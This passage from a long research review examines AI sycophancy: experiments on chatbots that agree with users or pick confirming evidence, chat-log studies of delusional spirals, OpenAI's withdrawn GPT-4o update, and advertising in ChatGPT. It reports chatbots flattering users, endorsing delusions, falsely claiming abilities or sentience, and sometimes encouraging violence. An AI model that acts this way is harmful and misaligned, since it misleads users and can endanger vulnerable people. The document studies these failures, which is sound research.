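A model might also be right to give some weight to the user's beliefs. If a patient believes a tablet is making her ill, her belief is evidence about the tablet, and an assistant would be reasoning well if it judged the tablet more likely to be harmful.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate this kind of updating from deference. They asked models to estimate probabilities in tasks with no certain answer, such as predicting how a conversation would end, or judging whether an action was moral or acceptable in a particular country. Each question came in three versions. One included no opinion, one included the opinion of a named third party, and one replaced that person with "I". If a model treats an opinion purely as evidence, and has no reason to think that the user knows more than the third party, it should change its estimate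 by the same amount for either person's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues measured the movement in log odds. The table converts their figures for five models into the probability that each would reach if it started at 50 per cent.

| Model | After a third party agrees with the outcome | After the user agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
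| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |

The user's opinion had a significantly larger effect than the third party's in all five models. But for GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the shift also appeared when the opinion was a third party's. A test without that comparison would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. For Llama 3.2 3B, the whole shift depended on who held the opinion.

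The comparison is imperfect because a user may know more about her own situation than a stranger does, in which case her opinion deserves extra weight. But Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outside opinion may suggest that the user shares it, so some of the movement in the middle column could be sycophancy too.

Deference also doesn't always make a model's estimates worse. Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the estimate each model should have reached from its own stated probabilities. The user's opinion generally pushed a model further from that estimate if it had already overreacted to the evidence, but usually pushed it closer, by accident, if it had underreacted. A sycophantic shift in an answer therefore doesn't prove that the user was misled.

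*BASIL* measured the probabilities that models stated, not the evidence they chose, but its design could be adapted to the migraine tablet example. Researchers could give a model all ten trials and ask it to pick the three that a patient most needs to know about. They would make the request once with no opinion, once saying that a named stranger expects the tablet to work, and once saying that the patient does. The trials and the wording of the request would otherwise stay the same, so neither the search engine nor the wording could affect the result. If the model picked more trials that favoured the tablet when the patient was hopeful than when the stranger was, neither the content of the trials nor a general response to the opinion could explain the difference.

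### What models assume the user wants

Such a result would not explain why the patient's hope made a difference. The model may treat her as someone who wants reassurance. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and others that traced sycophancy to models' assumptions about the user. The most common assumption was that the user wanted validation, and models often acted on it without stating it.

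Kumar and colleagues tested a related idea by training copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about why people use AI. In one set of documents, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another, they mostly wanted to exploit others. The researchers then gave each copy 300 requests for advice and had it rate, before replying, how likely the user was to be looking for validation or for an objective view.

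The copy given text about exploitative users was more likely to assume that people wanted validation. Yet its replies scored lowest of all the copies for validating the user, avoiding directness and accepting the user's framing. Assuming that a user wants approval is therefore not enough to make a model provide it. This copy also described users in terms such as manipulation and deception in 36 per cent of its accounts, compared with 8 per cent or less for the others. This may have made its replies less accommodating.

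## Experiments in which people learn from an AI that selects

Tests of models can show what an assistant leaves out, but the harm depends on what its readers conclude. Several teams have had people talk to chatbots that agree too readily, and most found that people became more sure of themselves. But in most of these experiments, the chatbot's tone, opinion and evidence all changed together. Batista and Griffiths came closest to changing only the evidence.

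### A rule about three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people online, using a version of a puzzle that Wason published in 1960. People try to work out a hidden rule for which sets of three numbers are allowed, given that 2-4-6 is allowed. Wason let people propose sets to test, and they overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their current guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" might try 8-10-12. Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, so they would be told that 8-10-12 was allowed, and their guess would seem right.

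In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sets. Each participant saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then showed another set, and the participant guessed and rated again. The game ended after one more set and one more guess. A guess counted as correct only if its sole requirement was that the numbers be even, so "even numbers increasing by 2" was wrong.

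Four of the five versions of the chatbot differed in how they picked the sets:

| Chatbot | How it picked the next set | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
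| Default | No instructions about picking sets | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the random chatbot found the rule five times as often as people with the default one. Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned this comparison, but the gap of 23.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other differences in discovery are much less certain. Each group had about a hundred people, so the gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was about six people, and it wasn't statistically significant. Discovery was significantly lower with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test.

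Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent. This means little for discovery, because their test allowed differences of up to 11.9 percentage points, more than the gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots. It means more for confidence, because the default and confirming groups were about 4 points apart, within a limit of 11.3, while the default and disconfirming groups were 26 apart.

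More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but they instead used a language model to recover partial answers and reduce the imbalance. If the people who left were the most confused, the results overstate how much the random chatbot helped. But even if 16 per cent of the random group had left before their last guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would fall only to about 25 per cent.

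The random chatbot may have done well because its sets contradicted several wrong rules at once. Three different numbers in random order increase only one time in six, so most participants would soon have seen a set like 14-2-8 and learned that neither order nor spacing matters. The disconfirming chatbot's sets only had to contradict the participant's current guess. If the guess was "increases by 2", it might show 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps and could lead the participant to another rule that was too narrow.

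None of the chatbots had instructions to pick the sets that would best reveal the rule, as a teacher would. Even with the random chatbot, seven people in ten failed to find the rule. Confidence in that group fell by 57 points after only two new sets, which suggests that many of those who failed still learned that they were wrong.

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically, but none about picking sets. Of the participants who used it, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so adding flattery didn't obviously make discovery harder than the default chatbot already did.

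It isn't clear why the default chatbot did so badly. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have learned from human ratings to agree, or may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it. They also suggest a model trained to continue text plausibly may favour examples that fit the user's stated belief. But the chatbot might just have continued the number pattern. After 2-4-6, the obvious next set is 8-10-12, which would support the guess "increases by 2" even if the chatbot's choice didn't depend on that guess. Batista and Griffiths compared the groups' results but didn't report how often the default chatbot's sets matched what the participant had just said.

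### A sample or a lesson?

In Batista and Griffiths' derivation, the chatbot produces whatever the user's guess predicts, true or not. In their experiment, every set also fitted the true rule, so the confirming chatbot was a factual sycophant. The set 8-10-12 was allowed, and participants guessed wrong because they never saw 14-2-8. The experiment supports the general idea that evidence chosen to fit a guess inflates confidence, but its chatbot is closer to the fact-bound one that Chandra and colleagues simulated than to the one in the derivation.

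The experiment also didn't directly test the prediction that such evidence brings people no closer to the truth on average. Testing that would require comparing how many people had the right rule in the first round and in the third, but Batista and Griffiths scored only the final guesses.

They also report no measure of how participants thought the chatbot picked its sets. Some may not have taken the selection into account, and others may have thought that the chatbot was teaching them the rule. Confidence ratings can't separate these two mistakes in this task, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20 and a participant thinks two rules equally likely. "Any even numbers" allows 1,000 sets, counting different orders and repeated numbers, and "even numbers going up by two" allows eight. The chatbot shows her 8-10-12.

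| How she thinks the chatbot picked the set | Factor by which her odds on the narrow rule rise | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| To match her guess (correct for the confirming chatbot) | 1 | 50% |
| At random from the allowed sets | 125 | 99.2% |
| To teach her the rule | 15,625 | 99.99% |

The last row uses a single round of reasoning about a teacher, with α at 1. The two mistakes produce very different odds, but both leave her almost certain after one example, so they look the same on a scale from 0 to 100.

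Real participants had more rules to consider, and their confidence changed much less. In the confirming group it rose by only 9.5 points over two sets, so some people may have partly discounted those sets. Others may have already been too confident to rise much. Average confidence in the random group must have started at 57 or higher to fall as far as it did, and the confirming group probably started at a similar level because everyone had seen the same first set.

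### Facts and friendliness

The number puzzle has low stakes and people have no strong feelings about it, so political opinions are a harder test. There too, the evidence an AI presents seems to change minds more than its flattery does. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them did the reverse.

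In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, another with one that affirmed their view, and a third with one that questioned it. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

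The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, tested which part of agreeableness matters. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated the participant. The researchers split the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, whereas validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

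This is the best evidence that a sycophantic chatbot's choice of facts has an effect that its praise doesn't. But the experiment compared giving some facts with giving none. No version that Hedrih describes gave facts from both sides in the same friendly tone, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from what the chatbot left out. Three good arguments for gun control might persuade a supporter almost as much even if three good arguments against it followed.

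Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied the tone of an AI's replies separately from the opinion they expressed. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a personal conflict adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either affirmed their actions in the conflict or disapproved of them. Half the replies of each kind were warm and human-like, and the other half neutral and machine-like.

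People who read an affirming reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The warmth of the reply had no significant effect on either judgment. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot's approval again made them surer they were right, by about one point.

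These differences are between approval and disapproval, so we can't tell how much comes from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. Rathje and colleagues had a control group that talked about pets, which makes it easier to conclude that agreement itself strengthened people's views.

### Why flattery goes unnoticed

People in the experiments mostly didn't see that a chatbot was only taking their side. If they had, they might have discounted what it told them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study viewed agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a model's ability and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more when it affirmed them, and often called such models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

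A reader who neglects selection will think the source is unbiased, and so will one who mistakes it for an honest teacher. An unbiased rating therefore shows that people haven't recognised the flattery, but not which of these mistakes they made.

Cheng and colleagues also found that approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. This fits the model of trust by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, in which a learner gives more weight to a source she thinks is helpful and well informed. But Cheng and colleagues only measured how objective people thought the adviser was and didn't assign them different beliefs about it, so the link might run the other way. People who already felt sure of themselves may have called the adviser objective because it agreed with them.

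Flattery may increase trust less than these comparisons suggest, because ordinary chatbots already flatter. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the "baseline" had no special instructions, and two sycophantic versions were told to validate the user, one mildly and the other without limit. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the objective version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. On questions without pressure, all four did about equally well.

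Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans discuss three everyday policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard, each with one of the four versions. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. If developers trained a model on ratings like these, it would become less like the objective version, but there is little sign that it would become much more sycophantic than an ordinary chatbot.

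Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in conversations about opinions, which had no correct answers, so the gap between the two doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They also instructed the objective version to correct people directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its independence. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which.

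Its effects on opinions were also less clear than those in the political experiments. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version they talked to, and average confidence rose by a similar amount in every group. People lost confidence in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent with the baseline, but the overall difference between the versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

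This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people in each group, used less heated topics, and compared sycophantic chatbots with a baseline that was already agreeable. On a set of questions about language technology research, that baseline agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time, while a model that ignored those views would agree about 50 per cent of the time.

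In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback on each from one of the four versions and revised them. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic version, but the final emails were no better or worse. Naveed and Fain note that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. One email was a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and nearly two-thirds of participants rated their written English as advanced.

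All these conversations lasted minutes. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, and concluded that sycophantic AI changes how users approach their closest relationships. They studied where people turn for support, so their results don't show whether weeks of one-sided facts would make people more certain or more suspicious.

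### What the advice left out

In Cheng and colleagues' work, the affirming replies were also significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. A reader who had upset a friend might see several sensible remarks about her own needs and nothing about how the friend felt. If she assumed the reply was complete, she would conclude that the friend's feelings didn't matter much.

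Cheng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that such replies lead people to focus more narrowly on themselves. Both explanations are possible, and their analysis was exploratory. The replies that left out the other person also told the reader that she was right, so the omission may have had little effect of its own. Researchers could test this by keeping the verdict the same and varying only whether the reply mentions the other person's side.

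Cheng and colleagues also left out a group with neutral replies, because people often read such replies as approval. This looks like inference from omission. A reader may assume that an honest adviser would have told her if she had behaved badly, so when the reply contains no criticism, she concludes that she did nothing wrong. She may equally have read into the reply what she hoped to hear. The observation comes only from preparing the studies, but it suggests that a chatbot could reassure people about their conduct just by not commenting on it.

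Cheng and colleagues also tested whether it matters who people think is advising them. They showed 801 people the same replies in the same neutral style, and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People gave higher ratings for quality and trust when they thought a person had written the replies. The largest difference, about one point out of seven, was in trust in the adviser's integrity. But who they thought had written the replies did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

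This may not conflict with the reference games, in which people drew weaker implications from ChatGPT's words than from an adult's. Players in those games had to work out what a speaker meant from a message the speaker hadn't sent, whereas the replies in Cheng and colleagues' study contained explicit verdicts. People may accept an AI's stated opinion as readily as a person's and still infer less from what it leaves unsaid.

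### The same facts for different reasons

The experiments differ in how far they separate a chatbot's choice of facts from its opinion and its manner.

| Experiment | Tone | Agreement with the user | Facts or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths, first four chatbots | No instructions | Varied through the examples | Varied, but always true |
| Batista and Griffiths, enthusiastic chatbot | Varied | Varied | Left to the chatbot |
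| Rathje and colleagues, third experiment | Could vary with agreement | Varied | Some or none |
| Cheng and colleagues, warm or neutral replies | Varied separately | Varied | Varied with agreement |
| Cheng and colleagues, human or AI author | Neutral throughout | Varied | Varied with agreement |
| Naveed and Fain | Varied with agreement | Varied | Left to the chatbot |

Only the experiment in the first row comes close to varying selection alone, but its chatbot wrote its own messages, so its comments may have differed along with its examples. Cheng and colleagues kept the text the same and changed its supposed author, but didn't tell people why the author had written it. To distinguish selection neglect from the assumption of teaching, an experiment would need to give people the same true facts and vary the reason for choosing them, and none of these experiments did that.

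An experiment could use the migraine tablet example. All participants would read that scientists have reported ten findings on a new tablet, and that either all ten are favourable or one of them is liver damage. An AI assistant would then show everyone the same three favourable findings. Some participants would be told that the assistant drew them at random, and others that it chose them either to inform the patient, to please her or to sell the tablet. A final group would not be told how the assistant selected the findings, as people usually aren't.

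Half of each group would first see the patient ask about the tablet hopefully, and the other half would see her ask suspiciously. This helps to show whether people understand flattery. Three favourable findings tell a hopeful patient nothing if the assistant wants to please her. But if she sounds suspicious, the same assistant will mention liver damage if it can, so three favourable findings mean that there is none. For someone who starts at 50 per cent and believes the stated reason, the right answers are:

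| Why the assistant chose the three findings | Belief that the tablet is safe, hopeful patient | Belief that the tablet is safe, suspicious patient |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59% | 59% |
| To inform her, omitting liver damage one time in twenty | 95% | 95% |
| To please her | 50% | 100% |
| To sell the tablet | 50% | 50% |

A participant who neglects selection would answer 59 per cent in every case. The group with no stated reason matters most. If people in it answered much like those told that the assistant wanted to inform the patient, they would be treating an ordinary chatbot as a teacher. If they answered like the random group while the other groups differed, they would be treating the chatbot's answer as a random sample.

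Averages could mislead. If half the people in the last group took the assistant for a teacher and half took it for a salesman, their average estimate would be about 73 per cent, even though none of them believed that figure. Researchers would need to look at the spread of individual answers and ask people at the end why they thought the assistant had chosen those findings. Asking earlier might create the suspicion the researchers were trying to measure.

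The experiments would also need to rule out general trust as an explanation. People who hear that an assistant wants to help may think better of everything connected with the tablet. One check would be to ask how likely the manufacturer is to treat its staff well. A helpful assistant would have no reason to mention this to a patient, so she can't infer anything about it from the assistant's silence. If the helpful assistant raised people's opinion of the tablet's safety but not of the manufacturer's treatment of its staff, the missing warning would be a better explanation than general trust.

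Researchers could run the experiment without lying to anyone. If the tablet is in fact safe, an assistant could select the same three findings at random or with any of the other aims, so researchers could actually run each process and use the cases where they all produced the same findings. TheSAMPLE wouldn't have to be unusually large either. Batista and Griffiths report standard deviations of 20 to 36 points in the change in confidence for their confirming, default and disconfirming groups. If answers here had a standard deviation of 30, about 140 people in each of the ten groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two. The total would be about 1,400 people, compared with 2,405 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

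## Observations of chatbots in use

Most of the experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot every day for months. The most detailed records of such use come from people who say a chatbot harmed them or from companies describing their own products.

### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Most public knowledge of real, rather than simulated, delusional spirals comes from journalists, doctors and lawsuits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study of one patient and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. Neither study analysed the conversations themselves. The paper also cites seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that include delusions and suicide.

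Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 people. Some had answered an online survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that sought volunteers whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed in this way. Journalists had already investigated several of the cases, and their reporting backed up the events in the logs. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they couldn't process and logs that showed no sign of delusion.

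The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine logs dealt with whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They drew the codes from their own reading of the logs and from clinical questionnaires about psychosis. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, and a score of 9 for the rest. The rates below are averages across participants, so each person counts equally however much they wrote.

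| What the message did | Average share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% |
| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% |
| Chatbot claimed abilities it lacked | 36.7% |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% |

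"Grand significance" means historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

The 37.5 per cent figure is unreliable. To check the language model, the researchers had three people judge 20 messages for each code. The model had found grand significance in 13 of its 20, but a majority of the judges agreed on only four of those, and never unanimously. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12 per cent, but 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. The uncertainty in that proportion alone would allow anything from about 3 to 23 per cent. The figure for sentience is much more reliable, because the judges agreed with 13 of the model's 14 matches.

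The code for explaining away contrary evidence comes closest to one-sided selection, and its definition includes cherry-picking. But it applies only when a message discusses the contrary evidence. A chatbot that never mentioned such evidence would score zero, so the 2.7 per cent doesn't measure how often chatbots left it out. The check doesn't help either, because none of the 20 messages scored high enough to count as a match.

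Moore and colleagues also give two figures, a third and 17 per cent, for how often a chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts. The second may be a slip, since they elsewhere report that chatbots *discouraged* violence in 16.7 per cent of cases. Only two participants wrote five or more messages expressing violent thoughts, so neither figure is strong evidence about chatbots in general.

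### What 19 logs can't show

The logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who reported harm and then kept only the logs with signs of delusion. They could have ended up with the same 19 whether one user in a thousand or one in a million has such an experience.

Moore and colleagues also cannot establish from the logs that flattery caused the delusions, because they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots ascribe grand significance just as often to amateur novelists who never lose touch with reality, the high rate in these logs would do little to explain the delusions. Users who are already deluded may also write messages that draw out grandiose replies. For example, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

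The same problem affects a finding about engagement. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking. But a few very long romantic conversations could produce this result even if romance prolonged none of them, because a very long conversation contains many messages that are each followed by many more. The researchers controlled for each message's position in its conversation, which doesn't remove the problem.

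The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that flattery could produce a spiral even in a user who reasons well. The logs are compatible with that, but they are poor evidence about a factual sycophant because the chatbots made so many false statements. One participant came to believe there was a way to see into the future, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to notify space agencies. The participant may have reasoned that a system that knew physics would have pointed out any error. But the chatbot also praised the decision, and praise could have had the same effect without any inference from what the chatbot left out.

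### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more data on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o than outside researchers have on any chatbot, but its account of withdrawing the update includes almost no figures. The account is most useful for its description of how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI's update included a reward signal from users' clicks and changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The updated model flattered people and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it generally did so.

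Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response over the testers' doubts. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

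OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it wouldn't help the migraine patient, who has no reason to become dissatisfied if she never hears about the liver finding.

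OpenAI has an interest in presenting the fault as brief and fixed. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is more credible because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is weaker because it withdrew all the changes together, so no one could tell from the withdrawal alone which of them was responsible.

The update also can't explain most of what Moore and colleagues saw, because it was in general use for only a few days, while the eleven dated logs cover periods of 346 to 1,006 days. Chatbots running on GPT-5, which OpenAI released later, were also sycophantic in these logs, although there was too little data to compare the two models.

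### Advertisements beside the answer

ChatGPT now carries advertising, which could create a commercial incentive to present some facts over others, but OpenAI says the ads do not influence its answers.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to US adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) says that by October the programme had reached 89 countries and OpenAI had reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Google also sells advertising around AI answers. Its reports to advertisers cover searches made through its AI search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

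In ChatGPT, a separate language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for ads that might suit it. If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator may search for shoes suitable for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. The system filters and scores the ads it finds, then holds an auction among the best candidates. It can also show no ad. With personalisation on, the orchestrator uses past chats as well. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI's staff say that it first assesses whether an ad would be useful to the user, then its value to the advertiser.

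OpenAI makes three claims about keeping ads apart from answers:

- **Selection:** The orchestrator runs separately from the system that writes the answer.
- **Display:** Each ad carries a "sponsored" label and appears outside the answer, usually below it.
- **Subject:** Ads don't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

If the last rule works, the migraine patient shouldn't see an ad for her tablet. But the boundary is less clear than the rule suggests, because OpenAI treats a person discussing her own mental illness differently from one learning about mental illness in general. An ad may be acceptable for the person learning about it.

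Users can't check whether an answer is independent of advertising, although they can see an ad's label and position. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favour a product without access to the training data and methods. It also expresses doubt that advertisers will remain content with a separate box. OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers are independent and promises that this "will always remain true."

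Outsiders could test part of this promise without seeing the training data. They could ask for product recommendations many times from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers named an advertiser. A difference would suggest that the ads had affected the answers. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a model trained to favour advertisers would do so in both accounts. Researchers would therefore also need answers from before each company started advertising. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees the ads rather than whether they affect the answers.

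Even if ads do not influence a chatbot's answers, a reader could still mistake an ad for teaching. Suppose she asks for help planning a shared dinner and sees a sponsored enchilada kit under some sensible tips. The ad fits her conversation closely, and she may assume that the chatbot picked the kit as the best available. But the system chose only among companies that had paid to take part, so she cannot conclude from the ad that no better or cheaper kit exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether a label prevents this mistake.

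She may also find it hard to avoid such ads by changing her settings. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* reports that turning off personalisation doesn't remove ads matched to the current conversation. The news site 404 Media tested the system by placing two ads of its own.

### What users think the assistant is trying to do

All of this matters less if users already suspect that an assistant may have aims besides informing them. The available figures don't show whether they do. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It didn't publish the metrics or the questions behind them. A user may leave an ad open because she finds it useful, hasn't noticed it or doesn't think it's worth closing.

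In one of the surveys of chatbot use that Moore and colleagues cite, 24 per cent of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health. That shows how many people might be relying on a chatbot's judgment in a sensitive matter, but not why they think it includes some things and leaves out others. The closest evidence is still experimental, such as Rathje and colleagues' finding that people viewed agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

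In the chat logs, a participant who had come to doubt the chatbot wrote to it that, if it had lied, this was because "you didn't know you were lying". The participant seems to have attributed the falsehood to ignorance and kept believing that the chatbot meant well. In the trust model by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, that would mean lowering the estimate of the chatbot's knowledge but not of its helpfulness. One message can't show how common this reaction is.

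A survey could show people the answer about the migraine tablet and ask why the assistant didn't mention side effects. They could answer in their own words before seeing a list of reasons: that there are none worth mentioning, that the assistant didn't know of any, that it wanted to please the patient, or that someone had paid for the answer. Only people who gave the first reason would be treating the omission as teaching.

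## Experiments on telling people how information was selected

If a reader wrongly assumes that a chatbot is teaching her, the obvious remedy is to tell her how and for what purpose it chose its facts (*selection disclosure*). But most of the labels researchers have tested disclose only that an AI wrote the text, that an adviser has something to gain, or that a chatbot may flatter its users. Such labels often lower people's opinion of the source but usually have little effect on what they believe or choose.

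### Four things a label can disclose

In the treatment example, a source reports "benefit", and the user wants to know whether the treatment also does serious harm. A label could show her who the author is, what interests the author has, what rule was used to select the information, or what was left out.

| Disclosure | Example | Belief that there is no serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | "An AI wrote this report." | Anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90 |
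| Interest | "The manufacturer pays us." | Anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Selection rule | "We report benefits and never mention harms." | 0.50 |
| Omission | "We left out a report of serious harm." | 0 |

The range in the first two rows depends on how far she trusts the source. Let q be the probability she gives to a source that says "benefit" regardless of the truth. Otherwise, she assumes that it is a teacher and reasons through one round, as before. If the treatment is harmful, such a teacher says "benefit" one time in nine, so she expects to hear "benefit" with probability q + (1 − q)/9. If the treatment is safe, she is certain to hear it. Her belief that there is no serious harm is therefore

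1 / (1 + q + (1 − q)/9)

| q | Belief that there is no serious harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A warning that the source "may not mention harms" is true for every q above zero, so two readers can reach different answers without misreading it. One might take it as legal boilerplate, set q at 0.1 and stay at 0.83. Another might consider every value of q equally likely, which gives the same answer as a q of 0.5, and drop to 0.64.

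Knowing a source's interest at least tells readers which way it might lean. If a rival manufacturer paid for the report, "benefit" is more believable. But the label doesn't show how strongly the money affected the choice of facts. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, argues that disclosure works only if people can estimate how much the interest influenced the adviser and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no damage.

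A selection rule gives the patient the missing number, q. "We never mention harms" sets q at 1, while a believable promise to report every serious harm would make the word "benefit" on its own very reassuring. If the label describes what the source left out, she has the missing fact and doesn't need a discount. A bare count of omissions is less useful. If an assistant says it left out seven of ten findings on a tablet, she still needs to know why it chose those seven.

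People may not calculate a discount even when they can. Many of Enke's participants knew the selection rule and still ignored the hidden numbers.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

The longest line of experiments concerns human advisers who profit from giving bad advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing this conflict of interest could leave people worse off.

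In the experiment, 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers for six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. In one condition, advisers also earned money when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned money when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators knew this in only one of them.

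| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

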